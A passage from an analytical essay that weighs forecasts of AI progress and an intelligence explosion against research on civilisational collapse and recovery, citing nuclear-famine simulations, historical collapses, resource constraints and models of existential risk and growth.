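The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones and partly because different people made them at different times. AI research could be automated long before car repair, so the forecasts in the first and last rows could both be right. The difference between the fourth and fifth rows is harder to explain by milestone alone, because doing every task is more demanding than doing office work but is forecast to happen earlier.

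### What moved the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then fell from about 2030 to 2027 after METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

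Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They extrapolate from this figure in several ways and get median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use either METR's estimate or recent data from Anthropic and would share any errors in them. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, attributing the same 80 per cent of it to AI would put AI's own contribution at only 1.24 times.

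The group's range also implies a 35 to 65 per cent chance that white-collar work will not be fully automatable by the start of 2028. Mowshowitz, who agrees that the danger is urgent, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

### Questions about the explosion itself

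Few surveys have asked directly about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A small majority of respondents thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Many of them chose the middle answer, so the result was closer to an even split than to an endorsement.

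Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and that an intelligence explosion would follow in half of those cases. The chance of a century without an explosion is 60 per cent, three times the chance of a century without AGI. The two inputs come from different people and different years, but the example shows why a forecast of AGI is a poor substitute for a forecast of an explosion.

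Müller and Bostrom asked how soon machines that had reached the human level would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. This forecast has superhuman minds arriving mostly by gradual progress, much like Vinge's "soft takeoff".

Opinion also depends on where researchers work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. In the Cybernews poll a year later, 26.2 per cent of researchers thought that recursive self-improvement already existed, and 2.9 per cent (three people)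 thought it never would. The poll's definition required the process to continue with little human help, whether or not it accelerated.

### Forecasts that came too early

In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not come before 2005, and 2030 begins in just over three years. The window can't be scored as a probability because he didn't give one. The essay also predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023, AI had surpassed people at chess and many other narrow tasks, but no system had superhuman intelligence in general, so that forecast was too early.

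Other pioneers' forecasts were further off. I. J. Good guessed 1978, a date now 48 years past. The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 his colleague Marvin Minsky expected that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Each extrapolated from early successes on small problems. Lighthill later attributed this mistake to the combinatorial explosion.

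Some company leaders have repeated the error over shorter periods. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. However, the Ledger collects the "loudest" claims, which are likely to be more extreme than average, and grades near misses the same as distant ones. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, so Amodei was more wrong about the date and the rest of the industry than about the direction of change.

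### Forecasts that came too late

Since early 2025, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened:

- *Mathematics.* In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians have yet to validate it formally, but AI has also solved many lesser open problems.
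- *Revenue.* Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It reached $100 billion by July.
- *Software.* The Institute's experts predicted this spring that the longest 80 per cent time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen months.

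He included his own forecasts in the comparison and chose which ones to discuss. Benchmarks and revenue are also easier to score than the effects that would make AI historically important. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little impact on employment and national output by now. The boldest forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, predicted faster progress than occurred, even on measurable quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75 per cent.

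The recent record is a good reason to move the Institute's dates earlier, but a much weaker reason to change the 20 per cent. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress towards a milestone may still be right about the chance of a ban, a war or an obstacle that nobody has reached yet.

### Broad panels or people inside the companies

A broad panel brings together people with different training and incentives, so some of their errors cancel out. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them and gain if investors expect AGI soon, whereas most panellists do not. People who believe in an intelligence explosion are also more likely to join such a company. Superforecasters have shown they can judge probabilities well, a skill that a brilliant engineer may lack.

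Forecasting skill has been tested mainly on questions that resolve within a few years, often about politics, and AI changes faster than most panels can follow. AI Impacts' latest answers were more than 18 months old when it published them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Experts on the same panel also disagree, so a median forecast does not necessarily reflect a consensus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

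Employees can see unreleased models and failed experiments, which should help most with forecasts for the next year or two. When METR visited Anthropic, for example, the internal data surprised even well-informed outsiders. This access helps less with longer-term forecasts, because nobody at Anthropic has inside information about the politics of 2060 or about whether ideas will run out at a level of AI that no one has built.

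It is therefore reasonable to rely more on well-informed insiders, and on outsiders with access, for 2027 and 2028, and more on broad panels for the rest of the century. Someone who accepts a 50 per cent chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and applies the panel's 20 per cent chance of a century without AGI to the other half of cases, gets an overall chance of about 10 per cent. A deliberate slowdown would weaken the case for the 50 per cent estimate, and Anthropic has already begun a modest slowdown.

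By January 2028 it will be clear whether the AI Futures Project was right about the superhuman researcher, unless governments or companies have intervened. The panel's 80 per cent forecast can't be checked until 2100, but its shorter-term forecasts can be checked sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

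## History and simulations of collapse and recovery

Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He asked how far technology and population would fall each time, how long a cycle would last, whether full recovery was possible, and which disasters were the hardest to recover from. He listed a few speculative books and wished for more and better references. Since then, climate scientists have simulated the famine that could follow a nuclear war, archaeologists have measured how long earlier populations took to recover, and a few writers have estimated the chance that industry would return. The simulations show how most people could die, but there is much less evidence about what the survivors could rebuild.

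The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, cited in Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023), defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, such as specialised jobs and central control. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the subject for the Forethought Foundation, uses a stricter definition, under which nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government must fail together for more than six months. Most historical collapses meet only Tainter's definition, since a state can fall apart while its people keep their tools and skills.

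### What fails first when chip factories are lost

Chip manufacturing depends on very few suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced processors. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from one German firm and the lasers from another. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. Much of the very pure quartz for growing silicon crystals comes from mines around one town in North Carolina.

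If a war destroyed the Taiwanese factories but spared the rest of the world, the effects would probably come in this order:

1. *Within weeks*, companies would run out of new advanced processors. Existing data centres would keep working, so AI services would continue, but nobody could expand them much.
2. *Within months*, shortages would spread to ordinary goods, because Taiwan also makes many older kinds of chip. In 2021 a shortage of cheap chips led carmakers to build millions fewer cars than planned.
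3. *Over several years*, the installed processors would wear out. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 processors, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the processors or their memory. If each fault had destroyed a processor, about 9 per cent would fail every year, and half would be gone after seven years. The true loss would be smaller, since many faults disappear after a restart or repair.
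4. *Meanwhile*, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own American plants would expand. A new factory takes about three years to build and equip.

This would badly interrupt AI progress but leave the technological base intact. Losing ASML and its suppliers would do slower, more lasting damage. Existing factories would run until they ran out of spare parts. Engineers would then have to reinvent machines with more than 100,000 components, and some of the knowledge they needed would never have been written down. Chipmakers could fall back on older machines from Japan, so the world would still have computers but would lose perhaps a decade or two of progress in chips.

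A permanent loss would require wider destruction. Chip factories need a steady power supply, pure chemicals from several continents, and tools that themselves contain chips. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two main Ukrainian producers of purified neon, a gas used in chip printing, stopped work. They had supplied roughly half the industry's needs, yet chip production continued because manufacturers had stocks and found other sellers. A narrow supply chain can survive the loss of a supplier if the rest of the world economy can respond. The outcome is much less clear if trade and electricity fail as well.

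David Manheim suggests in *Systemic Existential Risk* that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile and that this fragility could be inevitable. Lewis Dartnell, author of the rebuilding manual *The Knowledge*, and several academics Rodriguez mentions think civilisation would probably collapse if half the population died, or even fewer. One expert told her that some specialists put the threshold for economic collapse at 40 per cent of people dead or absent from work, but she found no written source for it. She is more optimistic because she thinks four billion survivors with undamaged infrastructure should be able to keep critical systems running somewhere. Most of the experts she consulted agreed it was exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere in that case.

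### Simulations of nuclear war and famine

A nuclear war would kill people far from its targets if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot above the rain clouds absorbs sunlight, heats up, rises further and can darken the whole planet for years.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated the resulting famine in a study in *Nature Food*. They assumed an amount of soot for each war and fed it into a climate model. They used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, along with the marine fish catch. Finally, they calculated how many people each country could feed. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States, its allies and Russia, with attacks on China too:

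| Soot, in million tonnes | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Share of world population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4 per cent |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14 per cent |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21 per cent |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31 per cent |
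| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37 per cent |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80 per cent |

The percentages refer to a population of 6.7 billion, because Xia and colleagues used food data from 2010. In the smallest war, calories from the four crops fall by an average of 7 per cent over five years, which would be a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss reaches 50 per cent with 47 million tonnes of soot, and about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years with 150 million. Temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C in the mildest case and 14.8°C in the worst. The effects last about a decade.

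These death tolls depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give half of their livestock's grain to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives the others nothing. Dividing food this way keeps deaths as low as possible without trade. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared equally across the world. Most deaths in the smaller wars would therefore come from a failure to share food. In the largest war, sharing could not make up for the lost harvests without new sources of food.

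### The dispute over soot

The amount of soot is the weakest part of the calculation. It depends on how many weapons hit cities, how much material burns, how much of that turns into soot, and how much soot rises too high for rain to wash it out. These factors are multiplied together, so moderate errors in each can produce a large error in the total. If the last three were each half as large as assumed, the largest war would produce about 19 million tonnes of soot instead of 150 million. Based on the table, that much soot would leave around one billion people without food instead of 5.3 billion.

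In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small nuclear weapons. Most of the smoke stayed low, and they found no serious global cooling. Robock and others objected that the suburb in the simulation contained too little fuel and that the fire model covered only the first 40 minutes. A later simulation at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the height of the smoke depended strongly on how densely fuel was packed. Much of the dispute is therefore about what modern cities contain and whether they would burn in a firestorm, as Hiroshima did, or in scattered fires.

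Xia and colleagues find some support in recent wildfires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke absorbed sunlight and rose into the stratosphere as their models predict. The fires are good evidence that soot rises this way, but weak evidence of how much soot a war would send up, because they lifted at most 0.02 million tonnes, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed every step from weapons to famine and found large gaps in the data, especially about fires and fuel.

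The largest scenario also has an extreme number of explosions. It puts 4,400 weapons on urban targets, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 3,900 deployed warheads worldwide in early 2025. Countries keep thousands more in storage, but in a real war they would aim many weapons at missile silos and airfields, and some would never be launched.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Xia and colleagues leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to the ozone layer. In 2025, researchers at Penn State simulated maize production and found that the largest war would cut it by about 80 per cent, or 87 per cent once they included extra ultraviolet light. Switching to seeds suited to short, cool seasons raised production by about 10 per cent in the simulation. Xia and colleagues do not model such changes, and they expect that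 farmers would struggle to make them all by the second year.

In the worst row, about 1.4 billion people would still have food, before subtracting those who died in the explosions. That is roughly the world population of the 1870s. Many survivors would live in places such as Australia, where wheat harvests hold up, and New Zealand. They would start with far more technology than people had in the 1870s, but they would soon have to replace goods they had always imported, including advanced chips, which neither country makes.

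### Pandemics and solar storms

A pandemic leaves machines and books intact but kills people who know how to use them. The danger is greatest for skills that few people have. If a plant can run with any seven of its ten specialists and half of all people die at random, the chance that enough specialists survive is only 17 per cent. The world's thousands of waterworks could pool their surviving engineers, but the sole supplier of a chipmaking tool would have no similar companies to draw on. Fear could do further damage by keeping healthy workers at home. A pandemic that killed half of all people would be far worse than COVID-19, which killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population.

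Solar storms would do the opposite kind of damage, since they kill almost nobody directly but can induce strong currents in long power lines. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. The largest storm on record, in 1859, disrupted telegraphs across several continents. If a similar one destroyed hundreds of large transformers, some regions might wait years for replacements, because manufacturers build them to order. The insurance market Lloyd's warned in 2013 that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for between 16 days and two years. The North American grid regulator concluded in 2012 that a widespread but much shorter blackout was more likely, because a voltage collapse would shut the grid down before most transformers overheated. Operators would also have some warning. Unlike the electromagnetic pulse in Vinge's "The Machines Stop", a solar storm would leave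 most small electronics unharmed, so survivors would still have the equipment to repair the grid.

### What earlier collapses destroyed

At the end of the Late Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, the palaces of Greece burned, the Hittite empire in Anatolia fell apart, and the trading city of Ugarit disappeared. Historians blame varying mixtures of drought, war, earthquakes and broken trade. Greece lost its writing system, Linear B, and had no writing for about 400 years. Only palace scribes had used it, to keep accounts, so nobody had a reason to teach it after the palaces fell. Other useful technologies survived and even spread. Bronze required tin from distant mines, but many regions had iron ore, and iron gradually replaced bronze. Egypt survived in weakened form, and the Greeks later adopted their alphabet from the Phoenician cities.

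*Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, 2020) argues that the western Roman Empire fell more gradually than the familiar story suggests, and that the process differed between regions. In Britain, people mostly stopped making pottery on the wheel, using coins and building in mortared stone within a few decades of Roman withdrawal. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands. Yet the eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years and kept much of the old learning.

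The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century, but Europe lost no major technology. Farmers abandoned poor land, wages rose, and printing arrived a century later. England's population didn't return to its earlier level until the seventeenth century. The plague shows that a society can lose many people without losing its technology, at least if most workers do similar jobs and can replace one another.

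Longer records suggest that populations usually recover. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) describes a study by Philip Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough measure of population over the past 30,000 years. Every region they studied had repeated declines. Most took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies with frequent declines tended to recover faster, which may be a bad sign for the modern world because it has little experience of decline. However, the regions that recovered had neighbours, migrants and a livable climate, and a global collapse might remove all three.

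### The Tasmanian case

Tasmania is the most famous example of people apparently losing technology over many generations. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 8,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers but hardly any from the last few thousand years. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland.

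The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this in 2004 with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to learn a skill from the best practitioner. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few get lucky and do better, and a large group contains more of those lucky learners. The average change in skill per generation is:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short, β (beta) is how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners who can copy from one another. Skill declines when N is below a critical value, e^(α/β − 0.577):

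| Difficulty of the skill, α/β | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 230 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 12 | 91,000 |

A group of 4,000 can therefore keep the easiest of these skills forever but slowly loses the other two. If Henrich is right, scattered survivors of a collapse could lose complicated crafts even if some of them were experts at first.

The archaeologist Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this explanation in 2016. They argued that the model depends on unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone can learn from the best teacher and chooses to do so. They also found that population size does not reliably predict how many tools hunter-gatherers have, and that climate and the risk of food shortages often matter more. Tasmanians may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed the clothes they sewed with them, and stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave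 them more food for less work. Henrich and his supporters replied that studies of Pacific islands show more complex fishing tools in larger, better-connected populations.

Tasmania is weak evidence for any particular minimum population, because nobody can tell whether people forgot a skill or no longer had a use for it. Rodriguez mentions a clearer case in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu, where people lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations, although they plainly had a use for them.

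### Why pre-industrial collapses may mislead

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, examined more than 400 societies for *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He finds that inequality and authoritarian rule often weakened states before they fell, and that ordinary people were often better off afterwards. In western Europe, for instance, people were taller and healthier after Rome than under it. But the skeletal evidence covers only people whose remains survived, and health may have improved because a smaller population has more land per person, whatever its government. Kemp's evidence is still a useful correction to histories written by and about elites.

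He does not expect a modern collapse to be so benign. Defeated elites used to fight with swords or muskets, but some now have nuclear weapons. Most people once knew how to farm, herd or gather food and could leave a failing state without starving, but most now have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure. Current threats such as climate change are also larger than those that brought down individual empires.

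Past collapses were nearly all regional, so survivors could learn from societies elsewhere. The Greeks got their alphabet from the Phoenicians, and western Europe recovered Greek and Roman works from Constantinople and the Islamic world. After a global collapse, survivors would have to rebuild from whatever remained, without outside help. But no earlier civilisation had printed millions of copies of its scientific knowledge or known that germs cause disease. Forecasts based on historical cases therefore probably underestimate both how severe a global collapse would be and how much its survivors would know.

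### Who would survive, and what they could learn

Rodriguez considered three disasters. In the mildest, half of humanity dies and the infrastructure is undamaged. In the next, 90 per cent die, with major destruction and a severe change in climate. In the worst, 99.99 per cent die and 800,000 people remain. She thinks extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third. It would become the more likely outcome only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

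Her main reason is that survivors could live on leftover supplies for between a year and a decade, which she calls the grace period, while they learn to feed themselves. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Another reason is that separate groups would be unlikely to all die out. If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that a ten-year winter or a disease that travelled between groups would break that assumption.

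In a draft on the later stages of recovery, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. Roughly 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. She therefore expects some survivors to relearn germ theory, crop rotation and basic physics.

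She also draws on Dartnell's book for the practical steps. Survivors could extract fertiliser and soap ingredients from wood ash, melt scrap metal, and make generators from car alternators. Some salvaged objects would save centuries of work. Inventors needed 200 to 300 years to make the first precise metal screws, for example, but anyone who finds a good one can use it to cut more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

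Books may help less than Rodriguez expects. She notes that Europeans mostly lost the art of building in concrete until 1824, although Roman buildings stood all around them, and argues that modern people have an advantage over the Romans because they have books. But the Roman architect Vitruvius described how to make concrete with volcanic ash in a book that monks copied throughout the Middle Ages. Builders also needed money, suitable materials and practical experience. Printing is a real advantage because a text is more likely to survive in a thousand copies than in three, but a text on chip design would be of little use to people who could not make pure silicon.

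### Harrison Brown's argument about ores and fuels

The geochemist Harrison Brown gave the best-known argument against recovery in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954), one of the books on Vinge's list. Early industry grew on rich ores and coal near the surface. People used these up and then invented machines to reach deeper and poorer deposits. If a catastrophe destroyed the machines, Brown argued, survivors could not reach the resources needed to rebuild them. *Mapping out collapse research* explains Tainter's related point that societies exploit the most accessible energy sources first, so each later unit of energy takes more effort to obtain.

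For metals, Brown's argument is now fairly weak. Copper miners once worked ores containing several per cent copper, and today's average is well under 1 per cent. But the extracted copper is still in cables and motors, in a far purer form than any ore. Industrialised countries hold roughly ten tonnes of iron and steel per person in buildings, vehicles and machines. If nine out of ten people died, there would be about 100 tonnes for each survivor. Rust would destroy some of it, and much of the rest is inside concrete, but a small population would still have enough for centuries. The survivors could run short of heat to melt the metal sooner than that.

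It is less clear whether survivors would have enough fuel. The world still has about a trillion tonnes of coal in proven reserves, more than a century of use at the present rate, but geologists define reserves by what modern equipment can extract. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Its output is evidence that a large amount of coal lies near the surface, but survivors without giant excavators could remove only a small part of the soil and rock above it. They would also have to live within reach of Wyoming, and the mine's coal is unsuitable for making coke for blast furnaces. Other deposits would suit some survivors better, but nobody has published a reliable world total for coal that people could dig with hand tools and simple pumps.

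Charcoal could replace coal for some purposes. Brazil still uses it to make iron on a large scale. Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850. If each tonne of iron requires a tonne of charcoal, and a hectare of managed woodland supplies a tonne of charcoal a year, making that iron with charcoal would have needed a tenth of Britain's land. Replacing the energy from all of Britain's coal, 50 million tonnes, would have needed about 15 million hectares, two-thirds of the island, at five tonnes of dry wood per hectare. A world with few people would have plenty of forest but little labour to cut and carry the wood.

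Dartnell examined this problem in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* He considered charcoal, water and wind power, and gas from heated wood, which powered many European vehicles during the Second World War. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) calls it an excellent piece that "unfortunately concludes" that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult.

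The answer also depends on how much energy a recovered society needs. Rodriguez cites an old windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That is a lot for a village with a few lamps, radios and machine tools, but it would support just over one person living like the average European, who uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year by her figure. Survivors could therefore have electric light and medicine long before they could support a chip industry. Chipmaking also needs tens of thousands of specialists and enough customers to pay them, which a world of 100 million people might lack even with unlimited coal.

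### How long recovery would take

Jehn adds up typical times from history to estimate how long recovery could take. He allows about 2,000 years to move from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 from there to modern industry. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept farming and writing would have to repeat only part of this. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial levels is likely if the environment remains suitable, but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

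Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, and takes 10,000 years as her best guess for how long an industrial revolution would then take if history ran again. She multiplies the speed by a factor for each advantage or obstacle:

| Influence on recovery | Effect on its speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials and depleted resources together | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
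| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible rejection of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development, reducing 10,000 years to roughly 100 to 3,700. Her pessimistic version, which treats Britain's industrial revolution as a lucky accident, gives 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so it might take twice as long as the first time.

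### The chance of never recovering

Only a few writers have estimated whether industry would return at all, and their questions are not quite the same:

| Writer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rodriguez, in her draft | 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery, even from hunting and gathering |
| MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | About 95 per cent with accessible coal, 90 per cent without |
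| Belfield, in a 2023 review | Permanent collapse unlikely, as is extinction through collapse |
| Jehn | No figure; pre-industrial levels likely, full recovery quite uncertain |

Haydn Belfield summarized his review that way in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's chapter on collapse.

The highest figures come from Rodriguez, who assumes that people will eventually rebuild industry unless a natural event, such as an asteroid impact, kills them first. She puts the yearly chance of such an extinction at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. Based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone, it could be as high as 1 in 14,000, and her pessimistic recovery times then give a 32 to 93 per cent chance of recovery. Both calculations leave out most of the disputed factors, including a permanent shortage of fuel, a population that never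 grows back, and wars between the survivors.

Rodriguez has since warned that parts of her draft are probably substantially wrong, and she now considers lasting stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason is extreme climate change, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. MacAskill's numbers allow for a fuel shortage but are also personal judgements. The report *Population After a Catastrophe* notes that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considers the long-term consequences neglected and calls the topic "rather grim and difficult-to-study".

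More historical research would narrow these estimates only a little. Even if historians found 20 past collapses that resembled a global one, and all 20 societies had recovered fully, a true 14 per cent chance of failing to recover would still produce that record one time in 20. Historians have no comparable cases so far, because no society has yet lost an industrial base and had to rebuild it without outside help.

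## The argument for settling space as insurance

A civilisation that avoided every collapse could still die out, because even a small yearly risk of extinction adds up. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving would be 90 per cent for a century, 37 per cent for 1,000 years, and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting the 50,000 years of Vinge's graph, humanity would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 72,000.

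The 0.1 per cent figure is an assumption that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate policy to decide how much weight to give future generations. The risk from nature alone seems far lower. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper estimate that Rodriguez used, natural disasters would have about a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within 10,000 years. Nearly all the danger on a long plateau would therefore come from people.

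The risk also need not stay constant. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, humanity would have an 87 per cent chance of surviving all future man-made dangers. Risk can also fall without new inventions. Governments have cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, mostly by agreeing to have fewer. But governments can reverse such cuts, and they would have many chances to do so during a plateau lasting thousands of years.

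### Whether growth is safer than a plateau

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think that the way to escape existential risk is to keep advancing technologically. They argue that a world that stays at one level of technology forever also keeps that level's risk forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and industrial pollution again, and after enough repetitions they would presumably suffer a catastrophe.

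In their main model, the yearly risk is:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume, and δ̄ is a constant. People give up the rest of their potential consumption for safety, including by forgoing profitable but dangerous activities. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so if technology doubles, the risk doubles if people consume all the gains and halves if they keep consumption at its old level and spend all the gains on safety.

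As people in the model get richer, they give up more consumption for safety, because another car is worth less to someone who already has two, while staying alive is worth more. Risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation of the present at 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk peaks about 25 years later. In this simulation, the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

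Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the obvious objection that new technologies bring new dangers. If each invention carries a one-time risk when it is developed, as in Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, developing inventions faster or slower makes no difference to the risk, and stopping is safest. But stopping is perfectly safe only if existing technologies are harmless. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), this holds as long as existing technology carries any risk.

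Suppose existing weapons carry a risk of 0.05 per cent a year, and new technology could remove that risk for good but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. Going without the technology is safer over the first 210 years and more dangerous over any longer period. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, going without it is safer for about 1,000 years. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high.

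The argument for growth also relies on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions lack of coordination as one thing that could prevent the fall in risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from such models. It suggests giving safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, because societies tend to value safety more as they get richer.

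In a stalled world, waiting is safe only if people can keep reducing the risks they already face. A stall in AI would not necessarily stop progress in medicine or arms control. But if technology as a whole levelled off, people would have to find safety another way, and Vinge proposed spreading out into space.

### Vinge's two reasons

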